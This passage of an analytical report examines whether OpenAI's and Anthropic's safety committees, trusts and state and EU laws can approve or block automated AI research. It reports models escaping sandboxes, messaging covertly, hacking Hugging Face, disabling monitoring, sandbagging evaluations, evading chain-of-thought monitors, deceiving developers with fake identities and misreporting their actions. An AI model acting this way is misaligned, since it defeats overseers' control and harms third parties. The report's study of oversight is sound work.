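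This argument is convincing as a warning to investors but much less so as a guide to who should approve dangerous research, partly because the Ben & Jerry's board lost for lack of power. The board could announce a policy, but Unilever controlled the business and got around it. A kill switch would only have let Unilever win sooner. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, takes the opposing view of such arrangements and focuses on the danger that an unchecked parent company poses to its subsidiary's mission.

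Unilever later removed the problem by separating off its ice cream business, a plan it announced in March 2024. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) examines this plan. A parent company can escape a promise to a subsidiary's board by reorganising. OpenAI would find this harder because its promises are to two state governments.

The OpenAI example is also weaker evidence than it looks. Fried and Reiter write that the directors apparently acted at least partly out of concern for the mission, but the later independent review found that safety was not the cause of the dismissal. The episode shows how hard it is to dismiss a popular chief executive, but not what would happen if a board blocked one dangerous project and explained why.

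Mistakes by an approver of automated AI research could do more harm than mistakes by Ben & Jerry's directors. If the directors were wrong, investors lost money and some people could not buy the ice cream they wanted. An approver who wrongly refuses automated research also costs investors money and may delay useful discoveries, but one who wrongly approves it could contribute to irreversible harm. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that AI could pose a major threat to humanity, and they do not claim to know whether OpenAI's insulation from investors is good for society.

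They also argue that investors would be unlikely to use a kill switch if humanity were really at risk. That is probably right in an obvious emergency, but the trustees are more likely to face a disputed estimate of a small probability, and the people deciding whether to overrule them would profit from believing the lower figure. Fried told Gioino that guardians "can't go too far" under such a threat. In a close case, a refusal would count as going too far. Since the listing, the threat seems to come from the founders and employees instead of investors.

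Fried and Reiter contrast these AI companies with the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, which answer to a charitable trust and a foundation funded partly by the companies' profits. Those owners rarely clash with investors because their interests are much the same. The OpenAI Foundation also benefits when its company prospers, so it resembles them more than its mission suggests. It should therefore be less likely to clash with OpenAI's investors, which makes it less dependable for anyone relying on it to refuse approval.

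It is harder to answer their argument that if only one or two companies have guardians, other developers will rush to take up whatever profitable work the guardians refuse, so society gains little. By late November, the companies themselves were proposing limits that would apply to everyone.

### A limit for every developer

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the first proposal, reported on 23 November in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies would adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone.

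Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and lower is better. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability *p* to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and the perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.08, means the model's uncertainty is on average equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely words. For example, a company might promise not to train a model with a perplexity below 6 until its monitors could catch a set share of deliberately planted misbehaviour.

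On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with safeguards before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's abilities improve. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their reasoning that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control, and call this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". They also praise competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, which makes it harder to tell how strict they want the limits to be.

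Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's loss figures. In it, Kaplan offered to work on shared measures and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could game it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

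These objections matter a great deal for automated research, because a model needs to write code and solve scientific problems to run experiments. A company could stop just short of the perplexity limit, give its model much more reinforcement learning and put it in charge of the experiments for the next model. This would not break the agreement, because the limit would restrict only the strength of the raw model and not the job the company gives it. Each company has a reason to prefer the measure that would restrict it least, but Kaplan's criticism could be right even if self-interest influenced it.

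The proposals come close to conceding that no company's committee or trust can hold back automated research alone. Anthropic concedes this more openly. Mowshowitz concluded from its prospectus that it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, and its commitments to delay depend on what competitors do. Altman and Brockman ask other developers to join them, but in the words Faisal quotes, they do not make OpenAI's commitment conditional on others agreeing. If they mean it, OpenAI's safety committee could hold the company to that commitment now.

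The pauses that both companies chose this autumn and summer suggest that an internal body could plausibly insist on a delay of weeks. A year-long refusal, while competitors automated their research, would put far more strain on the company's finances and its staff's loyalty. Nothing either company has published suggests that its overseers could sustain one.

An agreed limit would make such a refusal less of a disadvantage, because competitors would have to wait too. But under Pachocki's proposal each company would apply the limits to itself, including certifying that it had reached the milestone that allowed it to continue. The first company to certify its own monitoring could train the next model before its rivals, so the people deciding whether to certify would face the same commercial pressure as before.

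## What these bodies have done so far

The record of how overseers behave under such pressure is short and incomplete, and most of it comes from OpenAI. Only one overseer is known to have openly defied a chief executive, and it lost within days. Most of the other decisions were made in private, and outsiders often cannot tell who made them.

### The test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft used to share a Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models before either company released them to users. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before the board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the episode this spring when she testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model posed a huge risk, but believed the company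 needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

Microsoft made this decision without asking the board. It later acknowledged that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, and said the board had approved it afterwards, when approval could no longer protect anyone who had taken part. The case is small, but it is a close precedent for automated research because Microsoft already had the model, wanted only a limited trial, and could easily tell itself that a trial was not a launch.

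Piedmont Exedra reports that in the same trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, accused Altman of releasing a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and falsely telling others that it needed none. David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk about nonprofit governance, said that a board could not accept such conduct if it had happened. The court never decided whether it had happened. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims.

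### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They were Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Altman was back four days later. The dismissal is the only known case in which an overseer at either company overruled its chief executive outright.

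A later independent review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust and found that the directors had acted within their discretion. OpenAI published a summary but not the full report, so outsiders cannot see which statements led the directors to distrust Altman. McCauley testified for the 2026 trial that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo. If so, the directors doubted what he told them about safety procedures but were not trying to stop a dangerous model. A committee approving automated research would depend on the chief executive's office for the same kind of information.

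Campbell cared enough about the safety process to object to the test in India, but testified that Altman's return had seemed the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. An overseer that blocks a project can lose the support even of employees who share its worries, if they think the refusal will break the company.

Of the four directors who voted to dismiss the chief executive, only D'Angelo kept his seat on the board. He later joined the Safety and Security Committee. If he is still a member, having seen the dismissal reversed might make him braver or more careful.

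### A safety committee with Altman on it

OpenAI's board set up the first Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Earlier that month, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led a team working on controlling very capable AI, left the company. Fortune (2024) quoted Leike's complaint that OpenAI had neglected "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", and noted that Altman's role on the new committee might attract scrutiny.

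Altman was an original member of OpenAI's safety committee, so he could help write its advice about his own company's safety and then vote on that advice as a director. Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman were also original members, and Nakasone joined in June. OpenAI had already begun training its next major model when it announced the committee. The committee's first task was to evaluate the company's safety procedures, not to decide whether that training should continue.

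OpenAI's safety committee is not known to have blocked anything while Altman, the chief executive, was a member. Its main published result was a set of recommendations in September 2024, including that it become an independent committee of the board. Altman then left the committee (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). It is unusual for a committee to recommend a change that removes the chief executive from its membership. Whether Altman welcomed the idea or gave way to the other members is not public.

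### Two delays that OpenAI did not announce

In November 2025 Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because the committee's proceedings were confidential. Its two formal requests for delay became public only when he testified in court six months later (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

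Not For Private Gain called the testimony encouraging but noted that it gave no details of when or why the committee acted. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models were involved or how long either delay lasted. The delays may have come before or after Kolter refused to answer.

The committee appears to have overruled management both times, since managers had presumably planned to release the models sooner. But Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back, so the requests did not test what would happen if management refused. The word "request" is odd for a body that is supposed to have a right of approval. It may be politeness, or the committee may have treated its power as a strong form of advice.

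The lack of resistance could mean that managers accept the committee's decisions as final, or that the committee has asked only for delays they could easily tolerate. Their response to a request to cancel a launch might show which is true, but their agreement to a week's extra testing would not.

### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the most relevant case for automated research because it arose from internal work at OpenAI when no launch was imminent. It shows who makes decisions at the company when nothing formally requires the committee's attention.

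According to Not For Private Gain, models in training found a way to reach the internet without permission in May. From 12 May, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages on an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed the board that month but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed the evaluations three days later.

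The agents soon found another way to communicate. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They took more than 17,000 actions in a weekend, stole credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

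At least two of these steps, the 27 June decision to let the evaluation continue and the 7 July decision to restart it, were in effect approvals. Judging by the public account, the staff handling the incident made both decisions. It is not public whether they told the Safety Advisory Group, Altman or the committee. There is no sign that the committee agreed with management or overruled it, and the committee may not have known that a decision was needed.

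The activity was hard for staff to interpret at the time, and each warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was. But a part-time committee would have been even less likely to see the pattern, and it could have acted only if someone had passed the warnings on.

The committee's only announced role in the incident came afterwards, when OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR published a brief independent investigation with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. An unnamed, unreleased model had also played a key role in the attack, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had since deactivated it. OpenAI has not said who ordered the deactivation. That omission matters because an approver of automated research would have to make decisions like shutting down an in-house model.

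### The clearance of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming its Critical rating for cybersecurity. The company's accounts do not establish who approved the release. In the 1 September announcement, OpenAI wrote that "we believe" Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Neither that announcement nor *Safety overview* (2026), which OpenAI published with the release, names Altman or the committee. Under the Preparedness Framework, the formal decision belonged to Altman or his delegate. The committee probably also reviewed a launch this important, and if so it presumably agreed. Christiano probably took no part, because Axios did not report his appointment until 9 September.

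Whoever approved Astra had to weigh mixed evidence. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and put tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 in-house coding tasks, Astra was also flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often.

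However, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. It had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and was less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught and sometimes evade the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to hide.

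This may have been a good tradeoff for a release to customers, because a model that rarely misbehaves needs less monitoring. It is less attractive for automated research, where people would rely on the monitors because they no longer review the work step by step. If a model behaved well in tests but could hide what it was doing, they would have few other safeguards. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee considered this.

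Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting. Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers. Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but the institute was still concerned because the model also attacked targets it had described as real. An approver who had relied on OpenAI's tests alone would have formed too favourable a view of the model.

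### The holding back of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. It also failed to tell people about actions it had or had not taken (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

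Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to journalists as a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding "laziness" on difficult tasks. Jain may not have made the decision. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, described it as "seemingly unilateral", meaning that no regulator had forced it. The press accounts do not mention the safety committee, so the public cannot tell whether the committee demanded the cancellation, endorsed it or heard about it later.

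OpenAI has not said that the committee overruled management, which makes it somewhat more likely that managers reached the decision themselves. If the committee had overruled them, OpenAI would have had a good reason to publicise it, because that would have shown two attorneys general that the committee they had insisted on was working. But the committee's proceedings are confidential, and a company might also prefer the public to think that it had acted of its own accord.

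Whoever made the decision accepted a commercial cost. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. The decision is better evidence that OpenAI will give up revenue for safety than anything in its policies. Jackson credits the company for it but argues that governments should make such decisions, because competitors might not show the same restraint.

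The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra affected customers, but what happened to the model inside OpenAI is not public. The company planned to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. Its announcement did not rule out using GPT-6.1 for research, even though OpenAI had decided the model was too deceptive to sell. A model with those faults would be a poor choice to run experiments, since people would have to rely on its reports of what it had done. By then, OpenAI also required models of this class to pass alignment tests before staff could use them in-house, and these tests may have prevented internal use of GPT-6.1.

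### The Trust's appointments

Anthropic's trustees have mainly elected directors. Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, and the trustees elected Jay Kreps in May 2024, Reed Hastings in May 2025, Chris Liddell in February 2026 and Vas Narasimhan in April 2026. Narasimhan's election gave the trustees' choices a majority of the board, two years and seven months after the announcement, but that majority ended when Kreps left in May.

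Much of the delay was deliberate, because the trustees gained the right to the fourth seat only in February 2026. Two months is a reasonable time to find a director for a company of that size, but the vacancy that followed is harder to excuse.

Anthropic welcomed each of the four directors, and there is no public sign that the trustees ever chose someone management opposed or removed anyone. This could equally mean that the Trust works well with management or that it avoids disagreement. The trustees' discussions, including the names of any rejected candidates, are not public.

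### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided to offer Claude Mythos Preview only to approved organisations because of the model's hacking ability. According to summaries of a Financial Times report, the Trust encouraged this limited release. If that is right, it is the only known time the trustees influenced a decision about a particular model.

The trustees encouraged the restriction, but management did not need their approval to release the model. They had no power to forbid a general release, so if they changed anyone's mind, they did it by persuasion. Persuasion still has value, and it is how most boards influence managers. However, the reports don't show what management would have done without the trustees' encouragement. Anthropic's executives had strong reasons of their own to restrict the model, including the damage to the company if criminals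 used it, and the trustees may have strengthened a view that the executives already held.

The clearest objection on record came from the White House, which opposed on security grounds Anthropic's later plan to widen access from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The trustees' view of the expansion is not public. The expansion would have been a good test of their caution, because in April management had itself made the cautious choice.

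### Live internet access at Anthropic

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

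Anthropic's suspension of internet access was a broad restriction on in-house work, and the company imposed it without waiting for serious harm. Anthropic presented it as its own decision, and neither the Trust nor the board's safety and risk committee is publicly known to have asked for it. The suspension covers evaluations, in which staff test a model. Unless Anthropic applies the same rule to automated research, an agent might lose internet access while staff test it and regain it when it starts running training experiments.

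### Two resignations

Staff who leave can reveal things that overseers do not. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The closest thing to a response came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science. He personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*.

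By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra a few days earlier, which supports that reply. Robinson's criticism carries weight too, because few people were better placed to compare what OpenAI published about its models with what staff knew. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI's previous head of safety systems had announced they were leaving days before the Hugging Face attack.

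Neither company has disclosed whether its overseers heard these concerns before the resignations or spoke afterwards with those who resigned. Coxon's complaint was about the company's overall direction, not a breach of a particular rule, so Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches would not have been an obvious place to raise it. An overseer who wanted to understand the culture could have asked to interview both of them.

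### Decisions about automated research

OpenAI and Anthropic have published several decisions that affect how much of their research models may do. The table lists the main ones from 2026.

| Date | Decision | Who announced it | Effect on research by models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate entry-level research | Anthropic | None, though Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk |
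| August | Work on Astra-class models must meet stricter security rules | OpenAI | Paused workloads that did not comply |
| By September | Astra models must pass alignment tests before in-house use | OpenAI | A possible block, then a period of restricted use |
| 10 November | Anthropic has met its threshold for automated research | Anthropic | None announced |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra is High for self-improvement | OpenAI | Stricter security controls |
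| Late November | A 14-day wait before a new frontier model works on its successors | Amodei | A short delay |

None of these is a published decision of OpenAI's safety committee, Anthropic's Trust or Anthropic's board committee. OpenAI's alignment tests come closest to the kind of approval described in proposals for human control, because a model that fails them cannot start work. According to the system card, OpenAI also initially limits how widely staff may use Astra as a coding agent, and its monitoring system can page people who can stop a workload. But the company has not said who judges the test results or whether a manager can override them.

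Only the responsible scaling officer can be linked to a decision about automated research. The officer and Amodei had to approve the August Risk Report, so its publication implies that they accepted its argument that the risk from automated research was low. They approved an assessment of the models Anthropic already had, and at most indirectly approved the plans that depended on it. No published decision has allowed or forbidden a particular automated research programme.

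### Why the silence proves little

A good overseer might leave very little for outsiders to see, so a lack of visible action doesn't show that the committee and the Trust have ignored automated AI research. Suppose OpenAI's managers had planned to let Astra run a series of training experiments, and Kolter had told them at an early meeting that the committee would want human review of the largest ones. The managers would have changed the plan before writing it down, and the committee would have had considerable influence without vetoing anything.

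The lack of a visible veto is stronger evidence that a committee is powerless if an effective committee would be likely to produce one. Suppose someone thinks a committee is equally likely to be effective or powerless, and that a powerless one would never visibly veto a research project. If an effective committee would have a 60% chance of producing a visible veto over the period, seeing none should lower the estimate that the committee is effective from 50% to about 29%. If the chance is only 10%, because an effective committee mostly acts early and in private, the estimate falls only to about 47%.

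The lower figure is probably closer to the truth. Releases are public events with expected dates, yet the public learned that OpenAI's committee had formally delayed two of them only because its chair had to answer questions in court. A delay to an internal experiment would be much easier to keep quiet. It might also involve trade secrets, which would give even a company that wanted to be open a reason to say nothing.

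The companies' descriptions of their procedures are better evidence. OpenAI explained its new controls on in-house work at some length in August and September, and Anthropic explained its 14-day wait in November. Neither company said that a committee or the trustees had to agree before such work began, though saying so would have been reassuring and would not have revealed anything about a particular project. A committee can shape a plan early only if someone shows it the plan, and no published rule requires that for research. The most likely explanation is therefore that managers have seldom, if ever, asked either body to decide on such a project.

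OpenAI could settle much of this for its own committee in the annual report on its mission, which its agreements with the attorneys general require it to publish. Not For Private Gain has asked it to disclose there when and how the committee has required changes or delays. OpenAI would also need to give the number of research projects that managers submitted, the number the committee sent back with conditions, and the number it refused. Refusals alone would not be enough, because the count would be zero both for a committee that had reviewed forty projects and refused none and for one that had never reviewed any.

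## Outside rules that back an internal approver

Managers at OpenAI or Anthropic would usually break no law by starting an automated research programme without asking the company's safety body, because no statute in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to have such a body or to get its consent for a project. California does require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and New York will from January. An internal approver therefore has legal backing only to the extent that the company's framework gives it a role.

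### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it manages the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight. Putting a model in charge of its successor's training experiments would surely count as extensive internal use.

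Under the law, a company must have "internal governance practices" that ensure it carries out its framework, but the company chooses those practices, including who makes the decision. OpenAI's document for this law refers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix, which gives the decision to the chief executive, Sam Altman. Starting a research programme without approval from Altman or his delegate might therefore break Californian law, but starting one without the safety committee's knowledge probably would not. The committee's protection comes from OpenAI's memorandum with the state's attorney general.

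Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and continued to call its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Breaking a promise that appears only in the policy does not automatically break the law, and the Trust's right to approve certain Risk Reports may appear only there. Anthropic could still be liable for a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

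A company can also change its framework without anyone's permission, though it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Managers who wanted to bypass an approver could lawfully rewrite the approver's role first.

Companies also interpret their own frameworks, unless a court overrules them. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for models with High cyber abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this, arguing that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

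Only the attorney general can sue, and a court can impose at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million in late changes to the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and dropped the requirement to publish risk assessments of models that companies use internally. Companies instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of these assessments, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The office could learn about an automated research programme this way, but it has no power to stop one.

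Companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days. The narrow definition covers only a loss of control that kills or injures someone, catastrophic harm done by the model (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), and a model deceiving its developer to subvert its controls in a way that materially raises the risk of such harm. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, had earlier written a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Wiener thinks the veto was a mistake.

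SB 53 does more for staff. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and the company may not punish them for it. The company must also let them report anonymously through an internal channel, update them monthly, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. This exception fills a gap in Anthropic's policy, which has no special rule for complaints about the chief executive. But the law does not give Anthropic's trustees a right to see the reports. On a plain reading, it does not give Kolter and Christiano one either, because they are not directors of OpenAI's commercial company.

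SB 53's whistleblower protections may not cover an engineer who runs training experiments. However, California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of state law to the authorities, and SB 53 makes a breach of the framework a breach of state law. The engineer could therefore safely report a project that had skipped an approval the framework required. If the framework required no approval, the engineer would have less to report.

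The state has used older law where SB 53 is weak. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August, and his office announced a subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta argues the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and is therefore a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices. He also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified.

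The suit concerns work inside the company. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) calls this work "unsafe experiments". If Bonta wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it approves such experiments, which SB 53's fines cannot do. A settlement might bring that change sooner, for example by requiring management to get the safety committee's consent before certain training runs.

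### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Polk, large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks. These requirements largely follow California's, so they should cover internal use too. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the final version cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The Act has no whistleblower section comparable to California's, so staff must rely on the state's general labour law.

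According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules, going further than California. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

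The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion, or about 2,000 times California's maximum fine for a single violation.

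The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise during development. But these obligations depend on a company placing a model on the European market, and the Act exempts research and development before that point. If a company sold a model in Europe and also used it to run experiments in San Francisco, the European Commission could ask about the model's risks in general. It would have little basis for asking about a model used only inside the company.

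The EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, is more specific. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to follow their own frameworks and to assign oversight of systemic risk to the board in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body. They also agree to test models at suitable trigger points during development, which may include changes to a model's tools and permissions. This could catch a company gradually giving more research to a model it already uses, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's own policies can miss.

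The code's independent body oversees how the company manages risk. It does not have to approve projects.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No, from January 2027 | Yes |
| Covers internal use | Yes, if extensive | Yes, on similar terms | Doubtful if the model never reaches the market |
| Company must follow its own framework | Yes | Yes | If it signed the code |
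| Protects whistleblowers | Yes, with special rules for safety staff | Through general labour law | Yes, under a separate directive |
| Names the internal approver | No | No | No, but the code asks for independent oversight |

### The federal threat to state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the administration has to persuade a court that federal law already overrides the statute, or persuade Congress to override it.

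In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft AI bill that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). After seven weeks of comments they turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act, which has a narrower override. According to statements collected by Capitol Releases, the act would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce.

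Senate negotiators were working on a stronger text in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. By early December there was no sign that any of these proposals had become law. By its own terms, SB 53 would not apply wherever federal law overrides it.

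A federal law overriding the state laws could help or hurt internal approvers. It could help if it had auditors check whether a company had followed its own procedure, which California does not require anyone to do. But if it did not require companies to comply with their frameworks, bypassing an approver named in one would again be only a broken promise.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends California's approach as a way to learn about the risks before writing stricter rules, and adds that the state will need to respond to recursive self-improvement. One of its writers is Cuéllar, the former trustee who is now an Anthropic executive.

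### The duty of a public benefit corporation

A board that ignored a serious warning about an automated experiment might breach its duty under Delaware law to balance profit against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. It would probably still win in court, because the law treats directors as having met this duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over this balance.

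The duty does not specify which decisions a board must make itself. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" in Anthropic's prospectus that decisions such as releasing a dangerous model go to the board.

Only stockholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares can sue over the balance. For a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At OpenAI, which is not listed, 2% would cost billions of dollars, so in practice only the Foundation, Microsoft and a few large investors could sue. Anthropic was in the same position before its listing. At the offer price of $83, about 24,100 of its shares would now be enough, so 241 people with 100 shares each could sue together.

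The listing therefore made a public-interest lawsuit much easier to start. The plaintiff would face the lenient standard described above. The directors would probably not have to pay damages, because Delaware law does not treat a disinterested failure to balance as bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise, so the realistic goal would be a court order. A stockholder could also sue for losses if Anthropic had misdescribed its safeguards to investors, but that would compensate investors, not the public.

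The Trust itself probably could not sue over the balance. Its single share is far less than 2% of the total and, because it carries no claim on profits, seems very unlikely to be worth $2 million. The trustees would have to replace directors instead.

Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct, so members of the public cannot sue. If anyone affected by AI could sue Anthropic's directors, the directors could face suits from almost anyone in the world over almost any decision. But the rule leaves enforcement to stockholders, who have a financial interest in the project going ahead. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers, but few officials would use so drastic a remedy over one experiment.

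OpenAI's position is better because the Foundation is a charity and two attorneys general supervise it. No public official supervises Anthropic's Trust, which leaves the company and some stockholders to enforce the Trust's agreement.

### Biosafety committees

American biologists have worked with internal approvers for half a century. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, issued safety guidelines in 1976 after scientists raised concerns about early genetic engineering. An institution that receives NIH money for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material must apply the guidelines to all such research, even if someone else pays for it. Companies without NIH money can follow the guidelines voluntarily, but a few places, such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, require them to.

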